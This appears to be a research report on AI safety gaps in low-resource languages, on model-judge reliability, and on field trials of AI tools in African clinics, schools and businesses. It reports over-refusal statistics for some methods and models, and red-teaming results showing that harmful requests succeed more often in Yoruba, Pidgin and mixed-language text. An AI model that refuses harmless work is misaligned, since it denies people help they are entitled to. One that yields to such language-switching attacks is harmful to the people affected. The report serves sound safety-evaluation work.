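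It is difficult to make a model refuse more harmful requests without also making it refuse more harmless ones. A training method that targets parts of the model shared across languages seems to avoid this problem. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that the method kept refusals of harmless requests close to the original model's level, while AdaSteer, a rival method given the same data, refused 52.8 percent of harmless requests.

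Other researchers change only the parts of a model most responsible for harmful answers in a particular language. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises one such experiment. Changing about 3 percent of the parameters improved safety in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while preserving general ability. The paper also describes a method for text that mixes languages, as many people in India do every day. Harmful requests in mixed text succeeded about 69 percent of the time in tests, compared with 9 percent in English, and the method recovered about 80 percent of the lost safety.

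The more direct remedy is to collect or generate safety data in more languages. Lemofouet and colleagues review several attempts. CultureGuard, a filter for harmful content, was trained on 386,000 culturally adapted examples in nine languages and did better on non-English tests than filters trained on translated English data. SEALGuard, a filter for Southeast Asian languages, improved on the success rate of Meta's Llama Guard by 48 percent.

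Careful filtering can reduce the amount of data needed. In Hindi, 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Poor examples can also make models less safe. When researchers trained open models to copy a stronger model's refusals without first removing the unclear ones, the success rate of harmful requests rose by up to 16.6 percentage points.

Few African languages have enough safety data for training on this scale, so some researchers generate it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses templates to produce training and test prompts in 60 languages, with some cultural adaptation, and requires each harmful prompt to keep its harmful intent after translation. Templates make it easy to add a language, but fixed patterns are unlikely to capture the harms that local speakers would think of.

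Teaching a model a new language without safety training can make it less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which this happened even though all the new training data were harmless. This is a risk for developers in poorer countries who adapt open models to local languages. AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages, may be an example. Of the four models whose answers Oppong and colleagues examined, it was the one that most notably complied with harmful requests in English. But they didn't compare it with the model it was adapted from, so the cause is uncertain.

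Corrections made in English may not reach other languages either. Banerjee and colleagues describe tests in which edits to facts stored in a model often failed to carry over from English to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A developer who fixes a dangerous medical error in English would therefore have to check whether the model still makes it in Tamil.

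## How far the multilingual safety tests can be trusted

A refusal rate can mislead if the model did not understand the request or if the markers misjudged its answers. Even accurate marking can't make up for a test that leaves out local harms or covers only a few languages.

### Models that do not understand the request

A model that can't read Yoruba will rarely give useful help with a crime when asked in Yoruba, so it can look safe. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, checked for this by sending six models 400 harmful requests. They adapted 172 requests from existing English tests, wrote 228 about situations in Nigeria, and translated all of them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language marked whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. The table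 compares English with Yoruba, using about 120 answers per model in each language.

| Model | Refused, English → Yoruba | Understood, English → Yoruba | Harmful answers, English → Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 98% → 92% | 13% → 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% → 1% | 50% → 72% | 18% → 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 0% | 74% → 31% | 16% → 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% → 1% | 99% → 8% | 13% → 1% |
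| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 0% | 82% → 8% | 34% → 11% |
| Aya 101 | 5% → 0% | 68% → 28% | 60% → 25% |

Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers a third as often in Yoruba as in English, but this seems to be because it understood only 8 percent of the Yoruba requests. It refused none of them. Its harmful answers in Yoruba made up 11 percent of the total, more than the share of requests it understood, which may be because some answers repeated the request. Aya's lower rate of harmful answers in Yoruba also seems to come from poor comprehension. If Aya understood every request it answered harmfully, it gave harmful answers to 88 percent of the requests it understood in English and 89 percent in Yoruba.

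GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 gave more harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, even though Llama 3.3 understood less than half as many requests in Yoruba. The paper's abstract reports an increase in harmful answers for most models in the Nigerian languages, which is true of Pidgin (four of the six models) but not of Yoruba. The abstract also compares refusal rates of up to 69 percent in English with rates as low as 0 percent in Yoruba, but these come from different models. Gemini, which refused 69 percent of requests in English, still refused 55 percent in Yoruba. The largest drop for a single model was GPT-4o mini's, from 47 to 1 percent.

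Another problem is that, according to the comprehension figures, GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe. It refused nearly all of the other half, so the annotators may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers in English and seven African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Chichewa. It sorted them into harmful answers, refusals and deflections, which neither help nor refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals fell from 76.0 percent in English to 53.6 percent in the African languages, but its harmful answers barely rose, from 2.1 to 2.4 percent, because it deflected more requests instead. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals fell from 81.0 to 43.4 percent, and its harmful answers rose from 13.9 to 32.6 percent. A test that counted only refusals would make both models look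 much less safe in the African languages, although only Claude gave many more harmful answers.

Deflection is at best a rough sign that a model misunderstood a request. Gemini deflected 21.9 percent of the English requests, perhaps by answering a safer question, even though it surely understood them.

Matched harmless requests are a better check of comprehension. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a test of models that take spoken requests, found that they complied with 70.9 percent of harmless requests in a single language but only 55.7 percent when the speaker mixed two languages. Harmful answers rose from 16.4 to 20.9 percent. Misunderstanding can't explain that rise, because it should have reduced harmful answers too. In Bangla, misunderstanding could make models look safer, since *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) reports that models sometimes seemed to withstand abusive text with altered spelling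 only because they failed to break it into usable tokens.

### Judges that miss harmful answers

Many large tests use a language model (a model judge) to mark the answers because it is cheaper and faster than paying native speakers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led an exercise with government bodies from Kenya, Japan, Canada and other countries to check such a judge's marks against people's. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions.

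The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9 percent of cases) and Telugu (15.0 percent), followed by Mandarin Chinese (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In the other four languages, including Swahili, the rate was at most 5 percent. The judge was therefore not consistently worse in languages with less text. But the rates are not strictly comparable, because some teams translated only part of the prompts, and not every language included attempts to override instructions, where the judge did worst.

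The Japanese team published a breakdown of 400 answers from each model.

| Japanese answers | According to the judge | According to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, refusals | 16.8% | 38.0% |
| Model 1, unacceptable answers | 10.3% | 20.3% |
| Model 2, refusals | 37.5% | 56.0% |
| Model 2, unacceptable answers | 2.8% | 7.5% |

The judge passed 59 of the 111 answers that the annotators found unacceptable, and it rejected none that they accepted. It also missed many refusals. A test that relied on this judge would therefore understate both how harmful the models were in Japanese and how often they refused.

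Disagreements arose most often over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the judge tended to accept. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. The teams noted that a blunt refusal can seem impolite in Farsi, Japanese, Korean and French, and the models' refusals in Farsi were often indirect. A judge that mainly recognizes American-style refusals such as "I can't help with that" will tend to exaggerate the refusal gap in such languages.

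Weak knowledge of the language doesn't explain all of the judge's errors, because the models often answered in English. One model did so for more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts. In one case, a model answered a Telugu prompt entirely in English with steps for making an unauthorised deepfake advert, and the judge accepted the answer because it ended with a short discussion of ethics.

The human marks are also imperfect. Only one person marked the Telugu answers, and four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another or changed their minds. Annotators could see the judge's verdict, which may have made them agree with it more often.

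When people marked the answers, both models scored within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results in every language. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, cites the exercise as evidence that safety training can weaken outside English. The exercise supports that, but the loss it found was much smaller than the drops in refusal rates that other studies report, partly because it also counted safe answers that don't refuse as acceptable.

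If the judge is less accurate in one language than in another, it can hide a real gap in safety between them or create a false one. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 percent of requests in both English and another language. If the judge catches 90 percent of them in English but only 50 percent in the other language, the measured rates will be 18 and 10 percent, and the model will appear safer in the other language.

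Judges have done better in some Indian languages. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), kappa between the judge and native speakers was 0.81 to 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when they only had to decide whether an answer was safe. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 of their 60,000 answers, and agreement with GPT-4o, which chose among four labels, was about 0.64. That is enough agreement to trust the difference between a model with 1 percent unsafe answers and one with 50 percent, but probably not small differences between Odia and Punjabi.

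When native speakers marked 1,500 answers for Akinode and colleagues, they agreed with the judge less often in lower-resource languages and in scripts that models support less well.

Many researchers skip this check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mentioned model judges, 33 of which used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of those 33, 23 compared the judge with human marks or reference answers in at least one language, though sometimes only in English, and eight made no check. The review also cites a study of 25 languages in which judges were not very consistent across languages. Their average agreement was about 0.3 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa.

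### Harms that translated prompts leave out

A list of harmful requests translated from American English is unlikely to include incitement against a caste, forged West African exam results or a dangerous remedy from a local market. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety, and scored each on up to nine features, with 0 to 2 points per feature. The safety benchmarks averaged 0.81 for using locally derived categories of harm and 0.44 for covering dialects and mixed language. Eighteen of the 27 covered only standard written language.

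These scores depend heavily on judgment. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, only 51 percent of the scores matched exactly, although agreement was highest for local harm categories.

The review's examples show that translation can miss local kinds of harm and failures in everyday speech and regional languages. CultureGuard, a paper on a safety filter, replaced American Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but kept Western categories of harm. The Indonesian test IndoSafety has seven local categories, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

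Results from Nigeria also suggest that safety tests should include prompts written for local harms. Anyanwu and colleagues found that requests for stereotypes about Nigerian ethnic, regional or religious groups drew harmful answers 44 percent of the time in Pidgin, the highest rate of any category.

Translation can also change whether a request is harmful. In the joint government exercise, an English prompt about forging handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it. A Cantonese annotator in Canada had to assess a request for a T.S. Eliot poem that was no longer under copyright in Canada. But one team cut the error rate of its Bengali translations from 71 to 12 percent by having a model rewrite them for the local context and people correct the results.

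It is less clear whether local details make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. In TukaBench, models refused the culturally adapted prompts least often, but those prompts also tended to contain more detail than the originals, so the local setting may not be the cause.

*How I Aligned Your Model* makes a closer comparison between translated prompts and localised ones, which keep the same template but name a local group, event or institution. Across eight open models and two sets of requests, localised prompts had a higher rate of harmful answers in only 2 of 16 comparisons. Olmo 3.1, for example, gave harmful answers 13.7 percent of the time with translated prompts and 11.9 percent with localised ones. A model judge marked the answers, and the researchers localised only requests where a local reference fitted, so the averages may cover somewhat different requests. Some localised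 prompts did expose failures that the translated versions missed.

Oppong and colleagues also found little difference between translated and localised prompts inside small models. Localised prompts are worth writing because they cover harms that translated ones omit, but there is little evidence that they are generally harder for models to refuse.

Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only five systematically measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. People also disagree about what is harmless. When safety experts checked the prompts in *How I Aligned Your Model*, they agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones. GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8 percent of the supposedly harmless prompts in one set, and some of those refusals may have been reasonable.

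### Languages that few researchers test

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, examined nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and dropped 28 percent as unrelated to safety. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers did not state which language they studied, so readers could easily assume the results apply to every language.

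The review searched only the conferences and workshops of one research association, for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety". It therefore missed some work, and most of the African studies described here came later. But coverage was still thin in the newer review by Mustafa and Wu, where only 7 of 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of 10 capability benchmarks. Central Asian languages, Indigenous languages of the Americas and many African languages are largely missing.

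Even when a test includes a language, an average can hide a model's poor score in it. Yong and colleagues recalculated an earlier comparison in which Vicuna, an open model, had an average harmlessness score of 69.3 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. Judging models by their worst language instead of their average also changed which one looked best. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1).

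### Which claims about the language gap hold up

The claim that most models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English holds up well. All six models refused fewer in Yoruba, where people confirmed the refusals, and most of the newer models in TukaBench showed the same pattern. But a drop in refusals is a poor measure of added danger. Anyanwu and colleagues point out that Faruna's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash detected refusals automatically and didn't check comprehension. The 35- to 55-point drops it found in four Nigerian languages may therefore include many useless or irrelevant answers.

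Some models also appear to give more harmful answers in these languages, but others do not. GPT-4o mini's 23-point rise in Yoruba is the clearest case, because native speakers marked the answers and the margin of error is only about 11 points either way. Claude Haiku 4.5 is another likely case, although an AI model marked its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no increase, and Grok 4.3 gave fewer harmful answers in African languages (11.6 percent) than in English (17.9 percent). None of these is among the leading models of late 2026.

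English is not always the safest language. In the joint exercise, both models handled privacy requests worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

Precise figures for the safety gap between English and other languages are the least reliable findings. Llama 3.3 70B gave about twice as many harmful answers in Yoruba as in English when native speakers judged them. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the same model gave harmful answers to 13.0 percent of one set of English requests but only 5.3 percent of the translated versions. The second result averages many languages, uses different requests and relies on a model to judge the answers, and any of these differences could have reversed the gap. A single figure for how much less safe a model is "in low-resource languages" is therefore a poor guide to its safety in Yoruba.

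A ministry or clinic could test a model in its own language with a fairly small sample. Anyanwu and colleagues used about 120 answers per language from each model, which was enough to detect a 23-point rise in harmful answers but not to distinguish a 5-point rise from chance.

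## Field trials of AI tools in clinics, schools and small firms

Unlike capability and safety tests, which measure what a model does by itself, field trials measure whether health workers, pupils or shop owners do better when they use one. Few such trials have taken place in poorer countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a review that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health. Only 57 of them tested a tool for frontline health workers with real patients in a low-resource setting, and only 17 of those measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality, amount or cost of care.

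The table describes five trials that compared people's results with and without an AI tool.

| Place | Participants | AI tool | Comparison | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics in Kano, Nigeria | 660 patients and 21 health workers | Written feedback on a care plan | The same worker's plan before the feedback | Doctors' ratings and laboratory results |
| Clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya | 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers | Automatic alerts in the medical record | Officers with the same software but no AI | Treatment failure within 14 days |
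| Schools in Ghana | About 1,000 pupils | Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message | Pupils with ordinary maths lessons only | Maths test |
| Secondary schools in Nigeria | First-year senior pupils | After-school tutoring with a chatbot | Pupils without the after-school sessions | Test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI |
| Small firms in Kenya | 640 owners | Business adviser on WhatsApp | Owners with a standard business guide | Revenue and profit |

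### Laboratory tests in Kano

The World Bank's example of an AI tool that recommended too many laboratory tests in Nigeria probably comes from work at EHA Clinics, a private network in Kano. *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic* (McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues, 2024) examined how far better instructions to the model could help. The same team then ran a larger study with instructions meant to discourage excessive testing.

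*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, read the model's feedback and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them.

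| Test | Ordered by health worker alone | Ordered after AI feedback | Ordered by doctor | Patients with symptoms and an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.6% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

Despite its instructions, the model led workers to order over 50 percent more urine and anaemia tests. But it reduced malaria testing, which the workers already did more than twice as often as the doctors. The usual account, that a model brings American over-testing to a clinic that tests sparingly, therefore fits the urine and anaemia results but not the malaria result. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, so advice that leads to fewer malaria tests could do more harm in the rainy season.

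Whether the extra tests were a mistake depends on the standard used to judge them. The feedback added 27 anaemia tests, which found one case, a lower rate than the researchers got by testing everyone with symptoms. It also added 15 urine tests, which found one infection, slightly better than the general rate. A urine test costs about 50 cents, so finding one more case may justify a few more negative results. The doctors' decisions are an imperfect standard too. They failed to order a test for about nine in ten patients with anaemia, so an evaluator who treated local practice as correct would mark a useful anaemia test as an error.

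The doctors found something wrong with 64 percent of the workers' original plans. AI feedback lowered this by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from about 38 to 36 percent. Plans with the most serious expected harm also became slightly rarer, but the evidence for this is weak.

Academic doctors who only read the notes of 59 patients found that feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63 percent. The doctors who had examined the same patients saw a fall of about 4 points, again within the range of chance. The researchers had picked these patients because their plans had high or sharply changed harm ratings, so neither effect size applies to ordinary patients.

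Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure. The model prompted workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers credited them for this. The clinic doctors may have thought that the patient had come about something else and wouldn't keep up the treatment, or they may have underestimated the long-term danger. The study can't show which group was right.

Abaluck and colleagues cite research in which language models diagnosed written cases about as well as general physicians. A forecast based on those results would have been too optimistic for Kano.

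### Better notes in Nairobi

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads a clinical officer's notes as the officer writes them and flags possible mistakes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

The first large evaluation, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered about 40,000 visits. Researchers from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. They report that these results required both a tool that suited the clinic's workflow and active efforts to get clinicians to use it.

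Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then followed the patients in a randomised trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other.

After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because some clinics had very unequal groups. In Kawangware, for example, 329 patients saw an officer who had the tool and only 24 saw one who didn't. If patients at such a clinic are sicker than average, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. But the adjusted result was not statistically significant either, with a plausible range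 from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

A small benefit could still be worth having. The researchers' central estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that estimate is right, the clinics would pay about $8 in model fees for each failure prevented, at about $0.04 per patient, though software, staff and training would add to this. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the model's fee. Treatment failed less often than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. To detect a modest difference in hospital stays or deaths, they would have needed more than 100,000 patients.

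The notes improved with AI. Expert reviewers read 2,000 of them, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with AI. But the tool made no detectable difference to antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions or the care of malnourished children. Officers with AI also did not diagnose high blood pressure more often (4.7 percent of the adults assessed, against 5.5 percent without AI), although that condition accounted for much of the apparent benefit in Kano.

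The headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leaves out this difference between notes and health, but the University of Birmingham reports in the line below it that patient outcomes did not change significantly.

Some benefits may be too rare or too slow for a 14-day trial to detect. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't show how often the tool helps, but a 14-day trial might not count a child with a missed heart defect as a treatment failure.

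### Tutoring in Ghana and Nigeria

Trials in schools have had better results. In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues gave pupils two half-hour sessions a week with Rori, an AI maths tutor, for eight months, in addition to their ordinary maths lessons. The World Bank puts the effect at 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 64th percentile. Rori can cost as little as $5 a pupil.

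The comparison group did not get an extra hour of maths each week, so some of the gain may come from practice that a workbook could have provided. The researchers assigned whole schools to use Rori or not, and only 11 schools took part, so one unusually good head teacher could have affected the result.

In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues tested six weeks of after-school English tutoring using a chatbot based on GPT-4, with teachers in the room. Pupils who had the sessions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than other pupils on the researchers' test, but that test partly covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the other pupils had less chance to learn. The effect on the school's third-term exam was 0.21 standard deviations, which is probably the better measure of what pupils gained in their ordinary studies.

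The World Bank treats a gain of one standard deviation as equal to at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in poorer countries. By that measure, six weeks of tutoring produced about a year's worth of exam progress. The gain looks so large mainly because pupils in these countries learn so little in an ordinary year.

A forecast for Ghana and Nigeria based on American results would have been too low. The World Bank's comparison of tutoring trials includes ten estimates from the United States, with a simple average of 0.14, and three from Ghana and Nigeria, which average 0.29. But the American programmes were different, and several of the estimates come from one that alternated human tutors with a computer platform, so the gap can't be attributed to country alone.

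A Turkish trial shows that a tool's design matters. Pupils practised with either an ordinary chatbot or one with safeguards against copying answers, then took an exam without help. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 0.09 standard deviations lower than pupils who had practised without a chatbot. Those who had used the version with safeguards scored an estimated 0.05 lower. A ministry that gave pupils unrestricted access to a chatbot would have little reason to expect results like those in Ghana or Nigeria.

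### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues report a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan business owners. Some got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and decided for themselves how to use its advice, while the others got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no significant effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 percent, while weaker businesses did about 8 percent worse.

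A forecast based on American office work would have overestimated the average gain and been wrong about who gains. In a study of an American company's call-centre workers, the least experienced gained most from an AI assistant. The difference is probably due to the task. A call-centre assistant suggests a reply to a common problem, and the customer's response soon shows whether it worked. A Kenyan shop owner who asks how to raise profits may get several sensible suggestions, such as cutting prices, advertising or adding a product. She has to choose one that would work in her area, find the money for it and wait weeks for the result.

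The losses also count against the argument that informal traders have little to fear from AI because they have no employer to fire them. A trader can lose money by following bad advice, or good advice at the wrong time. The trial does not show how the poorest traders would fare, since participants had to be able to use WhatsApp.

### Why the tools did better or worse than expected

In most trials, several causes could explain a disappointing result. The Kano study is more informative because the researchers used GPT-5 to classify each of the model's suggestions. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53 percent would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear. These shares are approximate because they rely on GPT-5's classifications.

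Laboratory tests were the only category in which more suggestions moved away from the doctor's plan (53 percent) than towards it (40 percent). For general advice to patients, 25 percent moved away and 57 percent moved towards it. This suggests a mismatch with local testing norms more than a general lack of medical knowledge.

The lack of detail in health workers' notes caused part of the mismatch. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, suggestions about tests that agreed with the doctor rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that disagreed fell from 0.49 to 0.42. But across all categories, the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's. The World Bank suggests that models also lack local and seasonal information about disease. A doctor in Kano knows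 it is the dry season, but a model may not account for this unless someone includes it in the input.

The workers' own skill mattered too. They followed 37 percent of the suggestions that agreed with the doctor and 34 percent of those that disagreed, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. In one case, the model's suggestion was to confirm malaria with a positive test before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug, a mistake that a better model might not have prevented. The patient did turn out to have malaria.

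Users' satisfaction was a poor guide to any of this. Workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits, and they reported an error in only 0.5 percent. Having to explain each report in writing may have discouraged them. When they left the study, however, 56 percent agreed that the model sometimes made errors.

In Nairobi the problem was mostly that officers did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's most serious alerts and judged 92 percent of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent. The experts considered the officer's choice justified in 28 percent of cases. The alerts appeared automatically, so officers did not have to remember to use the tool, but nobody required or rewarded them for acting on its advice.

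However, the two studies used different standards. In Nairobi the experts judged the advice from records, while in Kano the researchers compared it with the plan of a doctor who had met the patient. Some Nairobi officers may have had good reasons that they did not write down.

Language probably had little effect in these clinics, because the tools worked from notes typed by staff rather than from patients' speech. In a Rwandan study described by the World Bank, researchers tested whether a model could make referral decisions from live recordings of consultations, and nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. The trials with typed notes therefore can't show how well a voice assistant would work in Hausa or Kinyarwanda.

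A tool can also help by changing how people spend their time. In a Brazilian experiment, software graded pupils' essays and wrote feedback. Teachers then spent more time discussing structure and argument with pupils, and the pupils' results on a college entrance exam improved. A test of the software's grading accuracy would not have measured this effect.

### Scarce experts and missing checks

AI can help more where no expert is available. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries, so even a tool that reads scans less accurately than a radiologist could be useful there.

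Speed can matter as much as accuracy. In Rwanda, patients screened for diabetic eye disease were 30 percent more likely to follow up on a referral when an AI system graded their scans immediately than when they had to wait for a human grader. In Bangladesh, AI screening for the same disease let clinics screen about 40 percent more patients per day. In the Thai clinics, however, Google's tool rejected a fifth of the images, so a shortage of human graders makes AI more useful only if the tool works in local conditions.

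The same shortage of experts also removes the person who would catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose an AI tool makes the right decision for 75 of 100 patients, and staff accept its answer unless they notice an error. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Per 100 patients | Hospital with a specialist | Clinic with a health worker |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions without AI | 90 | 55 |
| AI errors that staff catch | 20 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
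| Right decisions with AI | 95 | 77 |
| Gain from AI | 5 | 22 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 5 | 23 |

The tool helps the clinic more than four times as much as the hospital, but the clinic's patients still face more than four times as many wrong decisions. A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If that argument relies on a competent person reviewing every answer, the hospital's 5 percent error rate would be badly misleading for the clinic. A regulator could still reasonably approve the tool for the clinic, because 23 wrong decisions are far fewer than the 45 the health worker makes alone, but it would need evidence about the clinic to make that decision.

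The example also depends on the tool being better than the health worker. Kano's workers made many mistakes, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the clinic doctors saw hardly any improvement. In lung-health camps in Nigeria, adding AI-read X-rays to a check for symptoms found only eight more cases of tuberculosis and raised costs considerably. But in the Indian state of Maharashtra, the same kind of software was more accurate than human readers and cheaper. Scarcity makes large gains possible, but whether they occur still has to be tested in trials.

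All of the clinic trials tested AI with an expert within reach. In Kano, a doctor saw every patient, and no patient received treatment based on the model's advice. The workers said that outside the study they would have referred 77 percent of these patients to a doctor. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, doctors see only a small proportion of primary care patients in Nigeria. At a rural health post, the person reading the model's advice may have no one to refer patients to.

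Penda's clinics have regular audits and peer review, which would help staff notice a harmful pattern in the tool's advice. The Nairobi trial found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that it was too small to rule out rare harms. It also excluded patients who needed emergency care, for whom a wrong answer could be most dangerous. A health ministry could not use this result to show that the tool is safe in a clinic with neither audits nor doctors.

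### Whether the trials themselves transfer

Results from Kano or Nairobi may not hold in rural Nigeria or Kenya, just as results from Boston may not hold in Kano. Both clinic networks are private, urban and computerised. EHA has more staff than a typical public clinic, and staff at even its smaller site can reach a doctor by video or phone at any time. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might help more in clinics with lower standards of care than Penda's, because there is more to improve. That is plausible, but such clinics often lack the electronic notes the tool reads, and in Kano, poor notes seemed to lead to poorer advice.

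The Kano team chose a model that needed no local training. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* that many frontline providers have no medical records or training data, so only a tool that works without them could spread quickly. But the study itself relied on a custom record system and on research staff who accompanied patients from one step to the next, neither of which a public clinic would have.

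Research conditions also change how people behave. The Kano workers knew that doctors would review their plans, and they were not treating anyone. No patient pressed them for antibiotics, and they could not earn the clinic money by prescribing more. So they probably wrote fewer unnecessary prescriptions than usual, which left fewer for the model to prevent.

Small pilots with enthusiastic partners tend to overstate what a programme will achieve at scale. The World Bank warns of this with AI tutoring. The average effect across trials in five countries is 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect in Ghana. A school system that expands a pilot will also include teachers who never volunteered and schools where the phones don't work.

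All five trials used models that are now well behind the best available. The Nairobi trial, for example, used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was first released in 2024. Newer models would probably give better medical and business advice, so disappointing results from these trials are weak evidence about what a late-2026 model could do. Better models would help less with problems outside the model, such as a symptom that nobody wrote down, an alert that an officer ignores or a shop owner who can't afford to act on good advice.

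## Deployment risk frameworks read against recorded cases

Most AI systems reach the public without a field trial. Governments and companies rely instead on deployment risk frameworks (laws, standards and company policies). Recorded cases of harm are the main evidence that these frameworks can fail in poorer countries.

### How the frameworks decide what is risky

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as subliminal manipulation, and treats others as high-risk. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits (Annex III), and those built into regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) must test it, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses it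 (the deployer) must assign competent staff to supervise it. National authorities can demand documents and order unsafe systems off the market.

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but its high-risk duties have yet to start. They were due on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. A government that copied the Act today would adopt high-risk rules that nobody has yet enforced.

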